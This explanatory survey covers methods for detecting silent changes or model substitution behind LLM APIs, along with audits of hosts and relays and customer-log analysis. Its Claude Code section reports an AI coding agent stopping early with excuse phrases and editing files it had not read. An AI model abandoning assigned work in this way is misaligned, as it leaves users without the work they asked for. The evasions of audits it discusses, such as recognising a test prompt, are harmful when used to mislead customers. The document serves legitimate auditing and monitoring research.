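*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a far smaller test for services that return log probabilities. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, up to 20 of them on most of the services that return any. After ten such requests in each period, the auditor averages each token's log probability. With āᵢ and b̄ᵢ as token i's averages in the earlier and later periods, and m as the number of different tokens seen, the statistic is:

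S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If a token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.56, it adds 0.06 to the sum. The auditor averages the numbers because the same request doesn't return exactly the same ones twice. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix affects how it rounds its arithmetic. The auditor uses shuffling, as with MMD, to judge whether S is larger than this noise alone would produce.

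A one-letter prompt can reveal changes even in a model that writes insurance decisions, because most modifications alter all of a model's weights and so change its response to almost any prompt. A 33-token prompt improved detection by only about one percentage point over the shortest prompt.

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to see how small a change the method could detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, and they applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 290 versions in all. Some versions were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with a single example per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had weights removed, from about one in a thousand to all of them. The researchers mixed unrelated prompts into each batch to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

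Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5. Log probability tracking averaged 0.915, repeated testing on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions 0.878, and MMD 0.670. The 95% confidence intervals of the first two overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the trial doesn't settle which is better overall, but log probability tracking is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with log probabilities, $146 with MMD and $332 with the algebra questions.

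The differences between the methods are clearer for the smallest changes. Log probability tracking reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers deleted weights, it had an AUC of at least 0.9 with one in 1,024 weights deleted. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when one in 16 was deleted, and MMD only when half were. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

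An AUC isn't the same as power, because it covers all possible thresholds and an auditor still has to choose one.

The method's other weaknesses arise because it sends a very short prompt, "x", and checks only the log probabilities of the first token in the reply. In the researchers' survey of OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, only 23% of the endpoints that answered returned log probabilities. A provider can refuse requests for a single token, or recognise the prompt and return a stored reply. The method also misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers stop sooner to save computing time at busy hours.

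### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are tied or nearly tied.

A model gives every token a score, and the temperature T determines how strongly differences in score affect the choice. If "yes" leads "no" by d and no other token comes close, the chance of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). Suppose a minor update raises the score of "yes" by 0.02. The table shows what an outsider would see on a prompt where the two were tied and on one where "yes" already led by 1. The last column uses the formula from the previous section.

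| Lead of "yes" before the update | Temperature | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after | Requests needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% | about 157,000 |
| 0 (tied) | 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% | about 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | about 200,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | no practical number |

A low temperature magnifies every difference in score. On the tied prompt, it turns a lead of 0.02 into the equivalent of 2, which is easy to see in the answers. On the other prompt, it turns a lead of 1 into the equivalent of 100, so "no" never appears before or after the update. More generally, Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if one token leads. If two or more tokens are tied for the lead, the ratio grows without limit for almost any change to the weights.

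Exact ties should be very rare, but computers store the scores with limited precision, and the same noise that disturbs log probabilities can change which of two nearly tied scores is higher. The auditor finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 such prompts per model.

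The auditor first picks five border inputs as prompts and collects 50 answers to each. Each later check collects three more answers per prompt. In the trials, Chauvin and colleagues averaged the difference in token frequencies between the two samples over all five prompts and varied the threshold for raising an alarm. The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample but not the other, would produce far too many false alarms, because an unchanged model with two tied tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. With six answers, this would happen about 3% of the time.

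Border inputs were tested on a larger edition of TinyChange, with nine models and much finer alterations. The method had an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. MMD at temperature zero reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67. Log probability tracking did slightly better than border inputs on the same models, so an auditor loses little by using border inputs where a service returns no log probabilities, as long as the first token is visible. Some services hide the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, and the method can't work there.

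### Allowing for honest differences

All the tests so far treat any departure from the reference as evidence of a change. That is enough to compare a service with its own past, but not to accuse a provider of substitution. The experiment with two types of chip shows how small an innocent difference can be. Gao and colleagues began to address this in their audit by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model.

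*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, extends this to a pool of legitimate ways to serve a model. Its null hypothesis is composite, so a provider counts as honest if its answers fit any one of 16 to 19 configurations. These differ in temperature, the cut-off for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, system prompt and the precision of the weights.

The auditor needs a local copy of the claimed model but doesn't use it to write rival answers. It reads the service's answers and calculates the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Some points in a sentence are less predictable than others, so the method subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect on average at that point. For an answer as a whole:

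z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance. Answers from the claimed model should score around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. An answer from another model tends to contain some tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability, and these raise z.

A provider that runs the genuine model at a higher temperature also raises z, but for every answer. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one at which they sum to nearly zero. This removes most of a shift that affects the whole batch. If a substitute wrote only one answer in ten, the other nine keep the chosen temperature from changing much, so the substitute's answers still stand out.

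Finally, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. To set the limit, the researchers simulated honest audits under every configuration in the pool, found the count that each configuration exceeded in no more than 5% of audits, and used the highest of these counts. If the scores followed a bell curve, 200 genuine answers would include fewer than one above 3 on average. The limits were between five and eight because some legitimate settings, especially repetition penalties, make the genuine model write oddly.

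For the false-alarm trials, the company's researchers used real answers from 26 endpoints they had classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They allowed each endpoint a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, and the highest was 6.9%. No outsider can be sure that all 26 were honest, since the classification relied on the providers' descriptions and a short check that the endpoints applied the temperature setting.

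For the power trials, the researchers mixed answers from substitute models with genuine answers they had generated themselves. They used 30-token answers at a fixed temperature and answers of up to 400 tokens at default settings. The table shows the power when the substitute produced 10% of 200 answers.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
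| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Cheaper sibling (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller sibling (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper sibling (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
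| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the two lowest figures for short answers to 62% and 71%. It did not help with the long answers from the developer's platform, where power stayed at or below 7% at every sample size and substitution rate in the trial. The same older release was easy to detect when another company hosted it, so detection can depend as much on how a substitute is run as on which model it is.

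Substitution is even harder to detect when the substitute gives only a small share of the answers. At a substitution rate of 5%, it gives only about ten of the 200. For short answers from Qwen, the limit is seven odd answers, so nearly all ten would have to look odd for the test to detect the substitution. The test's power was therefore only 9% against the older release from the outside host, although it was 76% against DeepSeek's model.

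With the same pool of honest configurations, MMD and the rank test had no power against 10% substitution in the short-answer trials. This comparison probably favors *API-TAIL*, because its developers adapted the other two methods themselves and gave MMD only two answers per prompt instead of its usual ten. They also tested MMD with ten answers per prompt, on the Qwen model alone, and its power was still zero when a quarter of the answers were substituted. No independent group has replicated any of these results.

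The pool has to contain whatever honest providers do. When the researchers removed the repetition penalties from it, the false-alarm rate for one developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long ones. But the pool includes compressed weights, and endpoints that served four-bit copies almost always passed on short answers. A customer who paid for full precision would count those copies as substitutes. A statistical test can't determine which changes are legitimate, so the auditor has to establish that from the contract or the provider's published description.

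### Whether the change matters

None of these methods was designed to measure whether a model has become worse at its users' tasks. The best laboratory evidence on how detected change relates to performance comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared pairs of model versions on HumanEval, a set of automatically marked programming problems. Versions with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but MMD explained only about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.39). Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy, often because both versions got nearly every problem wrong in different ways. The fitted line predicts an accuracy gap of six percentage points at an MMD of zero, so a small MMD does not guarantee equal performance.

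They also measured the size of the accuracy gap without its direction, so a large distance could also mean an improvement.

The TinyChange results support the same conclusion. When between one weight in 1,024 and one in 16 was deleted, log probability tracking reliably detected a change that the algebra questions did not. Those questions are a narrow test, with ten attempts at each, and might miss real harm in other subjects. Still, a customer is unlikely to notice every change that log probability tracking can detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* treats the method's alarms as a cheap trigger for closer investigation.

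The most sensitive methods were also tested on the narrowest range of changes. TinyChange contains no compressed copies, changed system prompts, faulty servers or partial substitution, so these experiments don't show how well log probability tracking or border inputs detect them. In partial substitution, if the substitute answers one request in ten at random, a check of ten requests has a 35% chance of never reaching it, and a check of fifteen has a 21% chance. Either check would have to be repeated and its results combined.

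Most of the altered models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest had about 70 billion. The researchers sent prompts straight to a model, so no trial tested changes to the harness. No trial tested drift either.

The costs in the table below aren't directly comparable, because some are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices and others are for one audit of a cheaper open model.

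| Method | Access needed | Reference needed | Cost | Smallest change detected | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | Text | Trusted copy or earlier answers | $146 a year, hourly | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with power above 50% | Eight-bit copies, partial substitution, stray formatting |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text | Authentic local copy | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per audit | First pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples | Eight-bit copies; untested against a provider that knows the method |
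| Log probability tracking (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) | Log probabilities | Earlier responses | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning | Few services qualify; the prompt is easy to recognise |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | Text, at temperature zero | Earlier responses | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87 | Hidden reasoning; no trial on partial substitution |
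| Tail count (*API-TAIL*) | Text | Authentic local copy and a pool of honest settings | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes of chip time per audit | Another developer's model on 5% of requests, with power of 54% to 96% | Close predecessors; honest settings missing from the pool |

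## What testing of live services has found

The best-known test of a commercial language model over time is still the one Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in July 2023. They sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The answers had changed enough in three months to surprise readers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that OpenAI offered the two versions openly as different models, so the three weren't looking for silent changes.

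### The dispute over GPT-4

The most quoted result came from asking the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime", even if it couldn't tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They interpreted the fall in GPT-4's accuracy as a change in its default guess rather than a loss of skill.

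Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that mixture, so the March version seems to have had some skill with that prompt. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. This result is stronger than the original, but it doesn't show that the June version couldn't do the reasoning.

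The other famous example involved 50 easy programming problems. The researchers asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, and ran each reply as it arrived. The share of replies that worked fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started to put three backticks before and after its code. A chat window uses these marks to format the code, but software that ran the reply directly would fail on the first character. Once the researchers stripped out the extra text, 70% of the June version's replies worked, compared with 52% for the March version.

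### Open models at commercial hosts

Chen and colleagues could compare GPT-4 only with its own earlier versions, but when a model's weights are published, an auditor can check whether a host is serving the right model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models from Meta. They used their MMD test of wording ten times on each endpoint, and failed the endpoint if at least half of the tests detected a difference.

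Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed. A pass is weak evidence, though, because the plain-text version of the test rarely detects eight-bit compression, and Together had disclosed that it compressed models. The paper declares that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, and it states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

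Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights (an MMD of 0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The published samples suggest that Perplexity may have ignored the temperature setting rather than served a different model. When Gao and colleagues asked for the rest of a book citation at a temperature of 1, Meta's weights produced a variety of publishers and dates, while Perplexity's endpoint gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988" all three times. Meta's weights would also repeat themselves like this at a lower temperature.

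### Hourly and daily monitoring

A single audit can't show whether a service is stable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tested 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025, sending each the letter "x" every hour and collecting over 1.7 million responses. It compared the log probabilities in each block of 24 responses, about a day's worth, with those in the previous block.

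The researchers counted a change only if the statistic S, the average shift in the tokens' log probabilities, was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0. The first threshold kept naturally noisy endpoints from causing false alarms. The second corresponds to a typical token becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule is far stricter than the method needs in the laboratory. The researchers had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, and they accepted that they would miss small ones. A gradual change could also have gone undetected, because no day would differ much from the one before.

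Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of these appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were probably 35 separate events. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. This is partly because most of the sampled endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host other developers' open models. But the rates also differed: OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, together had one change in 9.7 endpoint-years of observation, while the other eight providers had 36 in about 33 endpoint-years.

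The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 to ask about changes observed by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the replies confirmed or denied a particular change.

Monitoring of this kind also depends on what providers allow. The method uses one-token requests, but within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models if they were sent through the marketplace OpenRouter. OpenAI's own service still accepted such requests, and nothing suggests that the new limit was aimed at auditors.

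Chauvin and colleagues later used border inputs to track 53 endpoints by their text output alone, checking each once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if an endpoint's answers stayed close to the original sample for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule.

That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier project, but the two rates aren't comparable because the endpoints, thresholds and season all differed. Eight events in three weeks is also a small sample for estimating a yearly rate. The four-day requirement excludes any change near the beginning or end of the period, and any fault the provider repaired within a few days.

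One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together began routing requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Together announced this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected a DeepSeek model that Together had replaced with a newer version on 23 January. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those two companies may have made a similar switch.

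A provider confirmed the finding of another monitoring project, which happens less often. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the first token of each reply with those from an earlier batch. In December 2025 the system detected a change at a host called Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

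In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used the same system to monitor Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at several companies that host it. Moonshot's own endpoint never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one almost every time the system checked. DeepInfra was probably not changing the model several times a day. A host that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware can give answers that vary all the time, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to distinguish a service that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

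### Developers that test their hosts

Moonshot has its own reason to care about these differences, since users may blame the model for a host's poor answers. In September 2025 it released the K2 Vendor Verifier, a public test of the companies that host Kimi K2. The test focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have other software do something, such as search a database. It sends the same prompts to Moonshot's service and to each host, then checks how often the host's copy calls a tool when Moonshot's does, and whether the call follows the required format. In Moonshot's early results, some hosts returned malformed calls that its own service did not produce.

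A verifier like this tests tool calls, which customers depend on. An insurer's claims assistant that can't form a valid request to the policy database will fail even if its prose closely matches the original model's. The developer also has the best possible reference, because it knows exactly how it meant the model to run. However, Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 itself, so it competes with the companies it grades. Publishing the test helps address this conflict of interest, since a host can rerun it and dispute the score. It also lets a host tune its service to the test, although customers still benefit if the host raises its score by fixing its tool calls.

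### Resellers and relays

A relay is a service that accepts a customer's request for a named model and passes it on to a provider, often at a discount or in a country where the developer doesn't sell. No developer vouches for these services. A relay can read and alter everything sent in both directions, and it can send the request to a cheaper model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 relays of this kind, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The team tested eight models at each of three popular relays. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends specially written questions and finds which known model gives the most similar replies. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. When the team checked the tool on six endpoints of its own,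 the tool wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false-positive rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches should be a mistake, though the check covered only three kinds of substitution.

The three relays also gave much worse answers to some questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the relays. On a legal reasoning test, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays.

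Yet the fingerprints identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three relays. At one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower on a mathematics competition than it did at Google, but its fingerprint also matched, and the MMD test found no difference in the wording of its answers to the same questions. The relay might have been running the right model but limiting its reasoning, or the tests might have been too weak to detect a substitute. Accuracy scores can also miss a substitution. The model that one relay offered as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The real versions of these two models score within two points of each other on a set of graduate-level science questions, so testing the relay with only those questions would not have revealed a substitution.

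In the newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They compared ten relays that charged less than the official price with ten that charged the same or more. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked every relay each question five times and compared its score with the score of fresh answers from the official service.

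Seven of the ten cheap relays fell short on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference (p = 0.07), so the audit suggests but doesn't establish that a low price is a warning sign. A stricter count gives seven against one (p = 0.02), but Wu and colleagues added it after the main comparison had missed the usual 5% threshold, and they warn readers not to treat it as stronger evidence. The relays also weren't a random sample, and the team treated five answers to the same question as independent, which makes the individual results look more certain than they are.

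Eleven to eighteen days later, the team retested 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Five were no longer flagged, and two were newly flagged. The table gives some of the results, with shortfalls in percentage points below the official service.

| Relay | Model requested | Shortfall, first round | Shortfall, second round | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R20 | Claude Opus 5 | 59 | 58 | Both rounds |
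| R11 | Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 28 | Both rounds |
| R17 | GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | First only |
| R19 | GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 0 | First only |
| R02 | GPT-6 Astra | −2 | 25 | Second only |
| R12 | Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 21 | Second only |

R19's small shortfall could easily be noise. The swings at R17 and R02 are harder to attribute to noise, and a customer who tested either relay only once would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other fortnight. Wu and colleagues did not test the official service against itself in the same way, so nobody knows how many flags would appear or disappear without any change at the relay.

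A relay that is not flagged may still be substituting another model. When the team mixed official answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, its test detected the substitution in only 4% of cases where Luna supplied a quarter of the answers presented as Astra's, and in 78% of cases where it supplied half.

Some of the other discrepancies were unrelated to accuracy. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, but none did so in the second. The team also checked 3,332 answers to coding and setup questions for malicious additions, such as a command to install an unwanted program, and confirmed none.

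The clearest anomaly was in billing. Providers charge by the token, and for identical requests five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At the six relays where the team could read its account balance before and after the test, the deductions matched the reported usage to the cent. One of these six had reported extra tokens, and it charged for them. It may have been adding a long hidden prompt to every request, which could also change the answers, or inflating the count.

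### A benchmark with different tasks

In April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some cited a drop in its score on a public benchmark. According to Techzine, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the two scores came from different sets of tasks. On the tasks common to both, he saw only small differences.

Adding harder tasks to a benchmark can substantially lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model passes nine of ten tasks in March. In April, the benchmark's maintainers add 30 harder tasks. The same model again passes nine of the original ten and 18 of the new ones, so its published score falls from 90% to 67.5%.

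A fair comparison between two test runs needs the same tasks, and enough of them. If a model passes 85% of 30 tasks on average, chance alone can make the scores from two runs differ by up to about 18 percentage points, or somewhat less if it tends to pass the same tasks each time. Using more tasks or running each one several times narrows this margin. The marking must also stay the same, especially if another language model does it, since that model may also have been updated.

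A benchmark's settings need as much care as its tasks. Anthropic had changed the default for how much computation Claude spends on each task. A benchmark that used the default would pick up this change, but a customer who had fixed the setting would not. Both results would be valid, but they would describe the service under different settings. Whoever runs the benchmark should record the settings, the harness and the full text of each answer, because nobody can rerun an earlier version of the service after it changes.

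Few public benchmarks meet these conditions for long, partly because of the cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions DailyBench, a project that ran a fixed set of tests on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

### Cause, intent and effect

Most of the changes and mismatches in these audits have no confirmed cause. An alarm alone gives little information about its cause. In the two best-documented changes, a machine had broken at Parasail, and Together had replaced the whole model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed an inexpensive test that compares how often two endpoints pick each option when asked for, say, a random number. In their controlled trials, the test rejected some endpoints that were running the right model and differed only in configuration. They conclude that a test of this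 kind can't distinguish a substitute model from a hidden prompt, a search tool or some other change in how a provider serves the model.

The operator's intent is even harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a model other than the one on sale, but they state that this does not show what the operator meant to do. In four of their 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 where the customer had asked for GPT-5 mini. These models usually cost more, so a relay would not save money by substituting them. The fingerprinting tool could have made an error, or the relay could have sent requests to whatever model it had available. A relay may also buy access from another relay and be deceived itself. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the operators, because the operators might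 then have changed the endpoints during the audit.

Researchers have studied the effect on users least. Neither of Chauvin's tracking projects checked whether an endpoint's answers got better or worse after a change. At least one of the 37 changes, at a host called Chutes, was probably harmless. The tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial edit to the software that turns tokens into words. The shortfalls that Wu and colleagues measured are probably larger than an ordinary customer would see, since the team deliberately chose questions that cheaper models get wrong. On routine insurance claims, a cheaper model might do nearly as well, or it might fail in ways that general-knowledge questions would not reveal.

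Even the researchers whose papers relied on shadow APIs don't know how this affected their results. Zhang and colleagues chose not to repeat any of the 187 studies, partly because the shadow APIs were too unstable and partly to protect the identities of the people who had used them.

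## What a customer's own logs can show

A deployer's logs record the work it actually gave the system, whereas the audits of live services used questions that researchers chose. The deployer can keep these logs without the provider's help. An insurer, for example, can store every prompt and draft, the model label returned with each draft, token counts, response times, every tool call and retry, and what the claims handler did with each draft.

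Coding agents, which are assistants that read, edit and run software, already save most of this. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected the logs of 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Both tools keep a file for each session with the user's messages, the model's visible output, the tool calls and results, the time of every event, and token counts for every request to the model. They store the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. Codex reports how many tokens were used for reasoning, while Claude Code reports only a total that includes them.

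### What each measure can reveal

| Measure | Hidden failure it could reveal | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version label | A replacement that the provider labels honestly | Nothing, but the label can stay the same while the model changes |
| Input tokens | A hidden prompt, or a harness that discards earlier conversation | Longer documents, longer sessions |
| Output tokens | Less reasoning, or an instruction to be brief | Easier tasks |
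| Latency | Different chips, a smaller model, less reasoning | Busy servers, slow tools, the network |
| Tool calls | Malformed requests, or an agent that acts before it has read enough | New tools, a different kind of task |
| Retries | Timeouts and unusable answers | Network faults, a changed retry setting |
| Human corrections | Drafts that are wrong more often | New staff, a stricter policy |
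| Abandoned tasks | Failures that nobody reports | Holidays, changed priorities |

Input tokens are the easiest of these to interpret, because the same request to the same model should always produce the same count. They can also show how a harness handles a long conversation. In the logs that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected, the total input grew at 99.6% of Claude Code's steps, as the harness added each new message and tool result to the earlier ones. Codex cut its input at 31% of the steps that began with a message from the user. If an agent's total starts to shrink more often than usual, somebody has probably changed the harness.

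Human corrections are closer to what the insurer cares about but harder to interpret. If handlers correct fewer drafts, the drafts may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped reading them.

Another difficulty is that normal use varies widely. The median session had 25 tool calls, but one session in a hundred had more than 1,438. A few long sessions can therefore shift any figure based on a deployer's total tool calls. The speed at which text arrived also varied, with a standard deviation of more than half the average for both products.

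### The Claude Code logs of early 2026

The best-known attempt to show degradation from a customer's logs concerns Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on the product's GitHub page on 2 April 2026. She and her collaborator Ben Vanik had been running more than 50 sessions at once on compilers and graphics drivers, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Vanik published the analysis separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models the complaint was about, did the analysis and wrote the text.

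| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reads per edit is a sensible measure because counting it requires no judgement about quality, and an agent that edits a file it hasn't read is more likely to break the surrounding code. But it only measures how the agent works. The analysis doesn't compare failed tests or later bug fixes between the periods, which would have been more direct evidence of worse code.

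The baseline also contains few edits. The 72 unread edits in the first period were 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 in the third period. The baseline was also unsteady, with reads per edit falling from 21.8 in the first few days to 5.2 by the week of 9 February.

Vanik's work changed over the same months. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March he began running five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. New projects may need more writing and less reading, and someone supervising ten agents will interrupt them differently from someone watching one. But the timing suggests that these changes are not the full explanation. Apart from those first days, the steepest fall in the data came between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, when reads per edit dropped from 5.2 to 2.8, and Vanik says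 he expanded the work only after that.

The most quoted figure comes from a script that Vanik wrote to stop Claude from finishing early. Whenever Claude tries to end its turn, the script searches its last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue" and, if it finds one, sends Claude an instruction to continue. The script had never fired before 8 March, but it fired 173 times in the 17 days after that, about ten times a day.

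The count of zero for the earlier weeks is weak evidence. Vanik added each phrase after Claude used it in an incident during the bad weeks, so the list would match those weeks better than earlier ones even if Claude had always made excuses at the same rate in different words. Some phrases also match legitimate remarks, since Claude may be right when it calls something an "existing bug". The total is uncertain too, because the published breakdowns add up to 149 by category and 176 by day. A fairer test would have drawn the phrases from a mixture of old and new messages with the dates removed, then counted matches per completed turn in both periods.

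A bigger problem is that the cost figures probably undercount requests in February. The analysis counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of this 80-fold rise to effort wasted by a degraded model. But the 1,160 edits in the first period were 7.1% of its tool calls, so there must have been about 16,000 tool calls by 12 February. In the *TraceLab* logs, each request led to 1.2 tool calls on average. At that rate, 16,000 calls would take more than 13,000 requests. The February count probably misses most of them, in which case the 80-fold rise is largely an artefact of the undercount.

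### Estimating reasoning that nobody can read

Vanik suspected that Anthropic had cut back the reasoning Claude writes before answering. He couldn't measure this directly because Claude Code had begun hiding the text by default. The share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% a week later.

Each block still carried a "signature". According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, this field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Encrypted text normally gets longer as the original gets longer, so a customer can estimate how much the model wrote without being able to read a word of it. Vanik's logs had 7,146 older blocks with both a signature and readable text, and the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The published figures imply this conversion:

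estimated characters of reasoning ≈ 0.38 × characters in the signature

By this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March, when all the text was hidden, it was about 600.

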